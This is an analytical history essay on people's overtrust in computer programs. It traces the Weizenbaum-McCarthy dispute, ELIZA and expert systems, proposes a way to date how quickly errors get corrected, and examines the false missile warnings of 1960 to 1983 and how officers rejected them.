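# Excessive trust in expert systems and other computer programs: historical cases and how quickly the errors were corrected

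## McCarthy's prediction, Weizenbaum's warning, and how to test them

Since the 1950s people have used computer programs to help them make decisions, such as whether enemy missiles are coming, which antibiotic to prescribe, or whether a village post office's accounts add up. The programs have often done better than unaided people. But people have also accepted a program's output when other evidence, some of it easy to see, showed that the output was wrong. The known cases run from the missile-warning computers of 1960 to the language models of 2026, and their consequences range from a brief alarm to deaths and wrongful convictions.

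The computer scientists Joseph Weizenbaum and John McCarthy, who argued on and off for a decade, leaned in opposite directions on whether people who trust a program too much soon find out and stop. Weizenbaum, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), warned in 1976 that institutions were coming to depend on programs nobody fully understood and would find it hard to stop. McCarthy, of Stanford University, who gave artificial intelligence (AI) its name, expected reality to correct such mistakes. He wrote in 1986 that the correction comes "rudely". The claim attributed to him, that it comes quickly, is slightly different and harder to satisfy.

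### Terms

Their argument came to focus on expert systems, the kind of AI program that businesses were buying in the 1980s. McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, defined an expert system as a program "intended to embody the knowledge and ability of an expert in a certain domain". *Expert Systems*, a text for a 1985 and 1986 exhibition at the Computer Museum in Boston, describes hundreds or thousands of rules, each with an IF part and a THEN part, which programmers had drawn from conversations with human experts. A wine adviser, one of the programs on show, might have a rule that if the main course is oysters, the wine should be dry and white. According to the museum, industry was using several hundred expert systems by then.

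A decision aid is any program whose output a person should weigh before deciding. Expert systems are decision aids, and spreadsheet models, radar warning displays and chatbots can be too. Overtrust means relying on a program more than its reliability in the case at hand justifies. The opposite error, underuse, means ignoring a program whose advice would have improved the decision.

The words "in the case at hand" matter because a program can be more accurate than a doctor on some cases and less accurate on others. Suppose a program reads adults' chest X-rays correctly 95 times in 100 and children's only 60 times in 100, while a doctor manages 80 in both groups. A doctor who always defers to the program does better on adults but overtrusts it on children, while one who never looks at it avoids that mistake but underuses it on adults. In a clinic with nine adult patients to every child, the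 program is right 91.5 per cent of the time overall, and that figure doesn't show either doctor that the program is less accurate than they are on children.

The children in this example illustrate a general weakness that McCarthy described in the same 1983 lecture, where the medical program MYCIN was one of his examples. He called expert systems "brittle", meaning that programmers could not easily extend them beyond their originally planned scope and that the programs "usually don't recognize their own limitations". Outside that scope, a brittle program presents wrong answers in the same confident format as its correct ones.

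Overtrust leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a program's wrong advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the program gave no warning. Both come from a tendency to follow a program's output instead of checking other available evidence. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and have measured it in the laboratory.

### ELIZA

Weizenbaum's worry began with a program he wrote. He arrived at MIT as a visiting professor in 1963, when the AI laboratory that McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had founded there was promoting time-sharing, which lets many people type to one computer and get answers within moments. Time-sharing enabled him to write a program that could hold a conversation, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. He called it ELIZA and published a description in 1966.

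ELIZA built its replies by rearranging the user's own words. It searched each typed sentence for keywords on a list, chose the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it, swapped the pronouns and put the pieces into a stock frame. In one of Weizenbaum's illustrations, ELIZA turns a user's remark that it seems to hate him into a question about what makes him think so. When it found no keyword, it printed a neutral invitation to go on or returned to something the user had typed earlier. A separate script supplied the keywords and frames. *The Limits of Computation* calls one script, DOCTOR, the program's most famous persona. It imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects a patient's remarks back, which was a shrewd choice because a therapist of that school can say very little about the world without seeming ignorant of it.

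People took the program far more seriously than its machinery deserved. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, Weizenbaum was shocked that users wanted to talk to the program in private, that therapists suggested automated therapy, and that some people believed he had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. The therapists were serious about their suggestion. The Open University's *A very brief history of AI* quotes a proposal for such a system, through which "several hundreds of patients an hour could be handled" in hospitals short of staff. The proposal kept the human therapist, who would help design and run the system.

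Weizenbaum had seen the danger early. Shrager's *How ELIZA's Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility* quotes Weizenbaum's remark that ELIZA showed how easily a program can create "the illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility". The illusion becomes risky when it extends to judgment, because someone who thinks a program understands her has a reason, though a bad one, to take its advice.

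Weizenbaum's tone was still mild in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). He argued that absolute understanding is impossible for both people and machines, and that whether a given level of understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation. His language was harsher by the time he wrote his book. *The Creator Who Turned Against His Creation*, a short web history, quotes him as saying that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

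That is a strong claim for the evidence behind it. Weizenbaum was reporting what he had seen and heard around his laboratory. He had meant to use ELIZA to study how people interpret a computer's replies, but he never did, which Shrager regrets. Nobody counted how many users held the illusion or for how long, and no one is known to have been harmed by it. ELIZA is good evidence that people will credit a program with judgment with very little reason, but much weaker evidence about whether they would keep doing so once it had bad consequences for them.

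### *Computer Power and Human Reason*

The book came out in 1976, and most of it is about things other than overtrust. Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who built expert systems, boiled it down to a short argument. As Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reconstructed it:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
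2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, since they must leave out whatever in human experience nobody can put into language.
3. So it is wrong to hand computers tasks that need understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

By this argument, using a program as a therapist could be wrong even if the program were perfectly accurate, so neither finding errors nor correcting them would settle the matter.

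Besides the moral argument, there is one about dependence. Many programmers write and patch a large program over many years, and by the time an organisation relies on it, most of them have left and nobody understands the whole program. Weizenbaum concluded that people end up making decisions with the help of rules that no living person could state. He also concluded that the rules become hard to alter, because anyone who changes one part without understanding the rest may make the whole system fail. Buchanan singled out a further effect, which is that managers, physicians and other decision makers stop feeling responsible for the consequences of a program's decisions.

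If Weizenbaum was right in this second argument, historical cases should show that errors in large programs persisted after people noticed them, and that the officials responsible were slow to treat the errors as their own.

Buchanan answered that the danger depended on who was using the program. In his view, a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it, and a program is less dangerous in anyone's hands if it can explain its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This answer is sensible, and it set a research programme for expert systems, but it depends heavily on the user. A nurse on a night shift or a clerk with a quota may understand the program's decisions but lack the permission or the time to override them. Buchanan knew that the design work was unfinished, since he ended with open questions, including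 how a program could convey its scope and limitations to the person relying on it.

### The exchange of 1976

McCarthy's review, published as "An Unreasonable Book", was much less friendly. In the opening of his March 1976 draft, McCarthy (1976) charged that Weizenbaum was using computer science as a supporting example for the view that the scientific picture of the world is morally wrong, and that he was hard to pin down because he often made an extreme statement and later contradicted it. McCarthy circulated the draft over the computer network, where the quarrel went on for weeks.

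In *A Response to John McCarthy*, dated 16 April, Weizenbaum (1976) said that most of the "main points" McCarthy had found in the book were misreadings. He had not claimed that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. He had written that he saw no way to put a bound on a computer's intelligence, but that this intelligence would always be alien to some human affairs. He did accept that there are tasks computers should not be programmed to do. McCarthy could see no objection to a computer therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses in exchange.

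McCarthy replied two days later in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). He answered the lobotomy example by arguing that an operation that destroys essential parts of a personality does not cure anybody, so the fault lies in calling it a cure. He reasoned the same way about computer models. When somebody puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, he wrote, "I don't want to criticize rationality or logicality, but merely the wrong assumptions". His examples were Meadows, whose computer model of world growth had been in the news since 1972, and the Defense Department.

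This passage shows how McCarthy thought about such errors ten years before his prediction. He thought a program's error lay in wrong data or, "worse yet", in an assumption built into the program, and that someone could find it and remove it. Weizenbaum thought the trouble lay in the relation between people and programs, which can't be fixed by correcting the code. A correction that satisfied McCarthy could therefore leave Weizenbaum's complaint unanswered, and Weizenbaum ended his own letter by remarking that it was no wonder they talked past one another.

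McCarthy did not favor careless use. He called work on a computer psychotherapist premature, and in the questions he proposed for a public debate at MIT he assumed that any such program would be tested for efficacy and side-effects with the precautions customary in medicine. That was a large assumption, because in 1976 no body was obliged to test advisory programs as regulators tested drugs. In the same letter he also touched on how long correction takes among careful people, remarking that if one of his own ideas had failed to win acceptance in "ten years or so", he could usually find something wrong with it.

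Some of McCarthy's colleagues saw more merit in the book than he did. Ben Kuipers, then at MIT, praised McCarthy's draft review and enclosed his notes on Weizenbaum's good points. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (Kuipers, 1976), he wrote that the book's harsh and sometimes shrill accusations obscured some important concerns.

The most useful contribution came from outside computer science. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist at Stanford who had worked with Buchanan on an early expert system for chemistry, had also reviewed the book. According to a note on his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the *New York Times Book Review* had requested and accepted the piece but, as far as he knew, had not printed it. He sent the text to McCarthy on 19 March.

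Lederberg (1976) had little patience with Weizenbaum's view that parts of the mind must stay beyond understanding, but he agreed with him about the facts of complex programs. He expected that programs for hard problems would have to grow from a starting design, because people could not write them out in full detail, and he accepted that their makers might then be able to solve problems without understanding how. He concluded that such a program has become "another experiment, to be validated only by experience", and that nobody should trust it merely because its designers believe they were clever enough.

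This is a third position, and it is stricter than it looks. People learn from an experiment only if they set it up so that a wrong result will show, record the results and are willing to act on them. A hospital that installs a program but never compares the program's advice with what happened to the patients has experience of the program but has not validated it. Lederberg's rule also forbids the common shortcut of treating an absence of complaints as proof of reliability.

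The dispute wound down in September, when Stanford was preparing to print the reviews by McCarthy, Lederberg and Buchanan as a memorandum. Weizenbaum (1976) complained that his earlier comments on Lederberg's review no longer fitted it, because Lederberg had revised it partly in response to them. He added that McCarthy, by contrast, seemed disinclined to modify "(I would say 'correct')" his own review. Lederberg (1976) answered the same day that he had changed exactly one sentence.

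### The prediction

In the next decade the argument turned to commercial expert systems. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had co-founded two AI companies, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which urged Americans to embrace the new programs. Weizenbaum (1983) reviewed it in *The Computer in Your Future* for the *New York Review of Books*, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck called him "the Torquemada of computing" in their reply. By the time McCarthy returned to the subject, people were selling the programs he had in mind, and Weizenbaum was a well-known opponent.

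McCarthy (1986) made the prediction in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, a text file from Stanford's AI laboratory dated 25 May. It was his answer to the second round of an electronic exchange. Weizenbaum had evidently objected that people were getting the impression that AI could soon produce wisdom about human affairs. McCarthy agreed that some people thought the field was further along than it was. He called such exaggerations unfortunate, but no more tragic in their consequences than others, such as the hope that some disease is about to be cured. "Perhaps someone will place excessive trust in ..." he wrote. He had not yet heard of this happening, and he predicted that "like all similar errors of overconfidence, it will be rudely corrected".

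His next sentence widened the subject from expert systems to computer programs in general. He observed that misplaced faith in programs had not yet done as much harm as misplaced faith in the seals of booster rockets. Four months before he wrote this, a failed seal had caused the space shuttle *Challenger* to break up, killing its crew of seven.

McCarthy does not predict in the passage how quickly the correction will come. A rude correction is harsh and probably sudden when it arrives, like a rude awakening, but it can arrive late. McCarthy's own comparison, the *Challenger* accident, is an example. The commission that investigated the accident traced damage to the booster seals back to a flight in November 1981. Engineers therefore had evidence against the seals for more than four years while NASA kept flying the shuttle, until the accident killed seven people and corrected NASA's confidence.

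McCarthy's prediction can be read in two ways, and both can be tested. The weaker reading is that anyone who overtrusts a program will eventually run into a fact that forces a change. The stronger reading, now associated with McCarthy's name, is that this happens fast enough to keep the damage small. Only the stronger reading offers much comfort to someone deciding whether to worry. McCarthy's argument also depends on it, because he offered the remark as a reason to think overtrust is no more tragic than other exaggerations, and a correction that took a decade and ruined lives would not support that conclusion.

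McCarthy's prediction was only an aside in a quick electronic reply, and he was cautious about at least one use of AI. In the same message, he supported the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, but wrote of AI's part in it, "Given the present state of AI, I hope it's not vital."

### What would make the prediction true

McCarthy gave no argument beyond the similarity to other errors of overconfidence. One could add that people who act on a bad program's output get visibly bad results, and because those results hurt them, they have good reason to look for the cause. Once someone finds it, a programmer can change the program quickly, because it is only text. If this argument is right, a program should be easier to correct than a bridge or a habit.

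Some of the history supports this picture. Lederberg recalled that in the early 1950s computer scientists expected machines to translate Russian well and to beat chess masters "within the visible future". By 1976 it was "no news" that these forecasts had failed. Anybody could read a bad translation or watch a lost game, and the people who had made the promises lost credibility and funding. Even so, the correction took most of two decades.

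Each step depends on a condition that may fail.

People who rely on a program can see its errors only if the truth reaches them from some other source. A forecast of rain can be checked by the next day, but an estimate of a patient's risk of dying within ten years can't be fully checked for ten years. Brittleness makes errors harder to see, because nothing in the output shows that the program has left the range in which it works. It is a little surprising that McCarthy, who described this failing so clearly in 1983, did not mention it in 1986. The person must also read the evidence as pointing to the program. If the computer shows that money is missing and the till seems full, a manager can conclude that the program has a fault or that the cashier is a thief. A manager who overtrusts the program will tend to blame the cashier, and the error will then seem to confirm that the program is right.

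The harm has to fall on someone with the power to stop using the program. Lederberg wrote in his review that "those who deify the machines deserve the human sacrifices" that may follow from neglecting their moral responsibility, but he did not say who would be sacrificed. A chess player who relies on a bad program loses his own games, but a government department that relies on one may save money for years while other people lose theirs. Those people must then persuade the department that its program is wrong, usually without access to the program. On the related question of whether people would keep AI under control, McCarthy openly based his confidence on incentives. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum in a file dated January 1988, McCarthy (1988) held that people could keep AI from getting out of hand "if people want to do so", and he expected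 them to want to because an uncontrollable AI would benefit no one. That reasoning does not apply where someone gains from a faulty program, at least for a while.

Finally, someone must be able to change the program or the way people use it. Weizenbaum's argument about incomprehensible programs applies here, because an organisation that cannot find an error cannot remove it and may be afraid to try. But people can switch off a program, or tell staff to check its output by hand, without understanding it. Switching it off requires only authority and an alternative, so the hard cases should be those in which the organisation has dismissed the people who used to do the job or thrown out the paper records they relied on.

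Even when all these conditions hold, they hold for one program at a time. A doctor who learns to distrust a particular diagnostic program has learned nothing about accounting software. McCarthy wrote of "all similar errors", but each error could be corrected and the next organisation could still make the same mistake.

### Dating a correction

"Corrected" can mean that an engineer fixed a bug, a minister apologised or a victim got her money back, and these may happen years apart. Comparing cases fairly requires dating each stage separately, and six dates are enough for most purposes.

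| Stage | What counts | What a long wait for it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| First error | The earliest known wrong output on which someone relied | (starting point) |
| First credible warning | The earliest specific report from someone placed to know, which others could have checked at the time | The errors were hard to see |
| Recognition | The body responsible accepts that the program was wrong | Those in charge did not believe the warning, or did not bear the cost |
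| Repair | Someone changes the program, or the way people use it, so that the same error stops | Nobody understood the program, or nobody had the authority or an alternative |
| Redress | Courts or officials clear or compensate the people harmed | The people harmed had little power |
| General safeguard | A rule, standard or practice appears that aims to prevent the same kind of error in other programs | The lesson stayed where it was learned |

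The time between the first credible warning and recognition of the error is the best single measure of overtrust. People may have had no way of knowing about the error before the warning, but after it they had evidence and still preferred the program. Whether a warning was credible must therefore be judged only by what people could have known at the time. Somebody doubted the computer before almost any disaster, and counting every doubt would make every institution seem to have ignored a warning. For the same reason, a bad outcome does not by itself prove overtrust. A program that is right 99 times in 100 will be wrong once, and following it that once may have been sensible.

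The stages can happen out of order. A company may quietly repair a program but deny for years that anything was wrong with it, so repair comes before recognition. Users sometimes develop their own routine for catching a fault before the maker admits there is one. Redress may never come, either because nobody was harmed or because the victims died first.

McCarthy did not say how many days or years would count as quick. A fixed limit would make little sense, because an hour is a long time for a missile warning and a month is short for an audit. A fairer standard is the harm done while people waited for the correction. The stronger reading of the prediction holds if the error is repaired before it seriously hurts anyone else. It fails if the error keeps hurting people after a credible warning, even if the eventual correction is rude.

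The scheme only partly fits ELIZA. Users began to credit the program with understanding in the mid-1960s, and Weizenbaum, who had written it, gave the first credible warning almost at once. The later stages are blank because no institution was answerable for what users believed, so nobody was in a position to recognise an error, and the program was working as designed, so there was nothing to repair. Shrager considers the underlying problem far more important now that chatbots built on large language models are everywhere. People have no particular reason to give up an illusion that does them no noticeable harm, and a test based on damage will tend to miss it.

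### The errors missing from the record

McCarthy wrote in May 1986 that he had not heard of anyone placing excessive trust in an expert system. That was probably true, but it is weak evidence that it had not happened, because people were only starting to collect such cases. In a note dated December 1986, Keith Price told readers of the SIGART Newsletter (1987), a bulletin for AI researchers, that a sister newsletter for software engineers had run a long item that autumn on risks to the public from computer systems. The software engineering newsletter's editor, Peter Neumann, hoped that developers of AI for critical uses would take software engineering more seriously. Before collectors like Neumann, a computer error that did not reach a newspaper or a court was likely to go unrecorded.

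The deeper difficulty is that a case enters any collection only after somebody has found the error. Suppose that ten programs began to go wrong in 2016. People discovered four of the faults within a year and three more within ten years, and the last three are still doing their work unnoticed. A historian in 2026 can list seven cases. Four of the seven, or 57 per cent, came to light within a year, which looks encouraging. The true share is four in ten. In symbols, if *D* is the delay before discovery and *L* is the time that has passed since the error began, the historian can average only over cases where *D* is no greater than *L*, and

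$$E[D \mid D \le L] \le E[D].$$

The recorded delays are shorter on average than the true delays, most of all for recent programs, whose slow cases have not had time to be discovered.

Some errors are especially hard to detect. Omission errors are less likely to be recorded than commission errors because a false all-clear gives people no reason to check, whereas people who respond to a false alarm discover that nothing is wrong. Some decisions also prevent people from finding out whether they were wrong. If a bank refuses a loan on a program's advice, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

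Any test of McCarthy's prediction must also allow for a bias in the other direction, because quick corrections are rarely recorded. When an accountant sees an absurd total on the screen and does the sum again, nobody writes a report about it. Such corrections must happen in great numbers every day, and they are what McCarthy would have expected. The cases documented at length, in inquiries and court judgments, are those in which something went badly wrong for a long time.

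Famous cases leave out both the errors corrected fastest and those nobody ever found, so we can't use them to estimate what fraction of overtrust ends quickly. But a single well-documented exception can refute a claim about "all similar errors". The records also usually show who could see the error, who was harmed by it and who could change the program, so we can check whether errors were corrected sooner when people could see them, were harmed by them and could change the program.

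Experiments and full audits avoid part of the problem. In an experiment, the researcher plants the errors and so knows how many the participants missed. In a full audit, someone checks every decision the program influenced against an independent source, including decisions nobody had complained about. Both are close to what Lederberg asked for. Full audits are expensive, and organisations seldom pay for one until they suspect that the program is wrong.

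## False missile warnings, 1960 to 1983

Military officers who watch for missile attacks are among the few computer users who routinely check serious alarms against other evidence. Four of the best-known false alarms occurred between 1960 and 1983. Each time, an American or Soviet warning system reported an attack, and officers rejected the report before anyone fired a weapon. These cases are the strongest early evidence that people can catch a computer's error quickly.

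### From a signal to a warning

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), which reported on an investigation for the Senate, described the American system at that time. Satellites and radars sensed launches, computers analysed the signals and distributed the results, and officers at four command posts decided what the results meant. The main post belonged to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Another belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. The third was at the Pentagon, and the fourth was the Pentagon's backup in Maryland.

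A warning usually began when a satellite detected the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor. A computer compared the glow with recordings of earlier Soviet launches and reported a possible missile if they were similar enough. A strict setting might have missed a real missile, so engineers kept the system sensitive and accepted many false detections. A real missile would come into view of a ground radar minutes later. The radar tracks the object itself rather than its heat, so it was unlikely to produce the same false detection as the satellite.

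The computers could not order a response. If the data looked odd, duty officers at the four posts held a conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a second conference brought in senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third would have included the President, but nobody had convened one by 1980. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events reached the second level, so the officers had plenty of practice at dismissing alarms.

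Officials had little time to decide how to respond to a warning. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take much less. In October 1979 a radar reported a submarine missile off Oregon, but the object was a falling rocket body. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), William Odom, a White House military aide, said that a 4 a.m. call about a missile warning had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

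### The moon over Thule, 5 October 1960

In 1960 there was only one long-range missile-warning radar, at Thule in Greenland, and there were no satellites to check its warnings against. It had been operating for five days when the moon rose into its field of view and it reported a possible missile threat.

A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If the echo returns after *t* seconds, the object is at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. An echo from a missile 3,000 miles away, about the limit of Thule's range, takes 0.03 seconds. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds, by which time the radar has sent out many more pulses. If the pulses leave every *T* seconds and the computer matches each echo to the latest pulse, it calculates

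$$R_{\text{apparent}} = \frac{c\,(t \bmod T)}{2}$$

and places the moon within missile range.

*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, a declassified history from 1975 by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, is the best record of how officers responded. It reports that the system predicted no impact points and that both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. The missing impact points were a good reason for doubt, because the system was supposed to estimate where missiles would land. Another reason was that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

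Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how long this took. *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a peace chronology from Det danske Fredsakademi, quotes a popular book's figure of twenty minutes. But the book mistakenly calls the radar White Alice, which was a communications network in Alaska. Twenty minutes is also longer than the roughly 15 minutes of warning the radar could give.

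Other popular accounts add dramatic details that the declassified history by Wainstein and colleagues does not mention. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) reports that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives the number of missiles as "dozens". Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* gives it as nearly 1,000 and also places the officers inside Cheyenne Mountain, six years before that complex opened.

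### Exercise data at NORAD, 9 November 1979

By 1979 the officers had satellites and several kinds of radar, which made checking much easier when NORAD's screens showed a mass attack on 9 November. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown sent President Carter a secret account of the alarm. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) recommended that the President have a chance to read it.

Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within sixty seconds, because some sensors sent data to them directly as well as through NORAD. NORAD's staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites showed no launches, though both were working normally. In under six minutes the officers concluded that the attack was false.

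By then, ten fighters had taken off in response to the alarm, and so had the President's emergency command plane, without the President, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents. Kimball wrote in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear forces to a higher alert.

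Brown was writing to reassure the President, and his timings may be too short. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive release, NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. That is hard to reconcile with an all-clear in under six minutes. Still, in both accounts the episode lasted minutes.

According to the National Security Archive, engineers were testing NORAD's main computer system, 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated attack somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers incorrectly reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and four months later its commander was still unsure whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD had previously asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was refused for lack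 of funds.

### The faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. SAC's display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. After that, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

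Hart and Goldwater reported that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, but they gave no exact time. The officers reached this conclusion because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks.

The cause was a failed chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random.

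SAC's bomber crews had started their engines anyway, because the duty officer had instructions to alert them at any indication of an attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. According to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, some SAC crews again started their engines, but this time the officers settled the matter without a second-level conference.

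### Petrov and the satellites, 26 September 1983

PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* attributes the fourth alarm to a new Soviet satellite system. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at its control centre near Moscow. His computer reported one American missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. The stakes were high because, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the Soviet Union at its peak kept thousands of warheads ready for use on short notice.

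Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In later interviews he said he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. Staff watching for visual signs of a launch had seen none. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because missiles launched from America would stay below their horizon for some time. He decided in about five minutes, but told the BBC in 2013 that he was sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. Investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

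Petrov had much weaker evidence than the Americans had in 1979 and 1980. His main argument would have led him to the wrong conclusion if someone had launched five missiles by accident. The incident is also less well documented, since the familiar account depends heavily on what Petrov and other Soviet officers recalled years later.

### Minutes to reject, months to repair

In all four cases the officers rejected the alarm long before engineers had dealt with its cause.

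| Alarm | Time to reject it | What stopped the same error, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | No reliable figure | Better filtering of echoes, at an unknown later date |
| NORAD exercise data, 1979 | Under six minutes, according to Brown | A ban on connecting the test computer without warning, within two weeks; a separate test site from September 1980 |
| NORAD chip, 1980 | "Within minutes" | A switch to a backup computer after three days; stronger error checks by October 1980 |
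| Soviet satellites, 1983 | About five minutes to judge, 23 to be sure | Reportedly cross-checks with another satellite, at a later date |

In November 1979 Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that the warning system corrected its errors before they could cascade dangerously. Seven months later he was explaining another failure. In *False Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum dated 2 August, he named three causes: the circuit had failed, the software had not caught the bad data, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending to the other posts. He thought fixing any one of these beforehand would have prevented the alarms or made them easier to resolve.

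The software contained simple error checks, but the computers removed and restored them as a message passed through the system. Suppose a check is an extra bit recording whether the number of 1s in a message is odd or even. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so changing one to the other should make the check fail. But if a computer replaces the old check with one calculated after the change, the wrong message passes.

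Brown wanted a stronger method called a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as a polynomial *M*(*x*) whose coefficients are its bits, and chooses a remainder *R*(*x*) so that

$$x^{r}M(x)+R(x)$$

is exactly divisible, in binary arithmetic, by an agreed polynomial *G*(*x*) of degree *r*. The receiver repeats the division, and if anything is left over, the message has changed on the way. With a suitable *G*(*x*), the method catches every burst of errors up to *r* bits long. Brown wrote in August that installing it would delay the main system's return to full operation by another three months. He also warned that if the same chip failed on the system as it then stood, some false messages would probably get through again.

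The other changes were simpler. NORAD stopped using blank attack reports to test its lines. It installed a display that showed its outgoing messages, and alarms that sounded when a real warning went out. SAC told its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's data with data direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers. This last change was the most relevant to overtrust, because the old instruction had required him to act on his display before checking it.

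Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined why the system was so poor. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a system of 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions, built by eight contractors under four contract offices. The military had made NORAD use standard computers unsuited to its work. Hart and Goldwater had also blamed slow purchasing rules, but GAO found no evidence that they had caused the delays or the false alarms. The separate test site, which NORAD had once failed to get money for, cost $16 million.

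NORAD planned to replace the whole system by 1988. In 1985 GAO reported that false events "have not stopped" and that modern equipment would not be ready before 1992. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of the five modernisation programs was operational after almost eight years.

Like the systems Weizenbaum described, this one was hard to replace and too large for any one person to understand. Engineers never established exactly how the 1979 failure happened. But the officers could reject the program's output or switch to a backup without understanding the program, provided they had data that had not passed through it.

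The reviewers disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country had not been close to nuclear war. But GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same alarms could have had worse consequences during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip let officials avoid asking why the system was so badly designed.

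### Smith on the limits of correctness

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, opened his 1985 paper "The Limits of Correctness" with the Thule alarm. Some computer scientists hoped to make critical programs safe by proving mathematically that they were correct. Smith argued that such proofs could not ensure safety.

Before anyone writes a program, its designers must decide which things in the world matter and how to describe them. This description is a model, and it always leaves things out. The specification states, in terms of this model, what the program should do. A proof of correctness can show that the program meets its specification perfectly. The program can still be wrong, because the proof can't show that the model fits the world, where the program's output has its effects.

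The false warning at Thule illustrates Smith's argument well. Suppose the specification was to report any object that moved in a certain way and whose echo appeared to come from within 3,000 miles. A programmer could have proved that the program did this for every possible input. The proof would have remained valid when the moon rose, but the warning would still have been false, because the designers had assumed that no echo would come from as far away as the moon. The real specification does not appear to be public, so we can't be sure that the program met it. But the published cause, echoes from the moon, fits Smith's argument much better than a coding error would.

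The repair seems to support McCarthy more than Smith. Once people knew the moon had caused the alarm, they changed the filtering so that it would not cause another, which is the kind of correction to a wrong assumption that McCarthy had in mind. The problem Smith raises is that nobody can list in advance everything a model has left out. Twenty-three years after Thule, a Soviet system gave a false alarm because its designers had not accounted for sunlight on clouds.

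Smith's argument applies less well to the two NORAD alarms. In 1979 test data entered the live warning system, and in 1980 a failed chip stopped the equipment from working as designed. Better engineering could prevent both kinds of failure without a better model of the world.

### How far the cases generalise

The two NORAD alarms show how quickly people can reject a computer's report when they have independent data and permission to use them. Most people who rely on a program have neither. The Thule and Soviet alarms show that people can sometimes recognize a false warning without a second sensor, but in both cases they relied partly on reasoning about what an enemy was likely to do, which is less dependable than independent data.

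The officers also had unusually strong reasons to doubt the warnings. They had seen many false detections, and they knew that a wrong decision could kill millions of people, including themselves and their families. Nobody stood to gain from believing the computer. If the officers waited, a false warning would become obvious within about half an hour, when no missiles landed. Errors in medical and financial programs can take far longer to discover.

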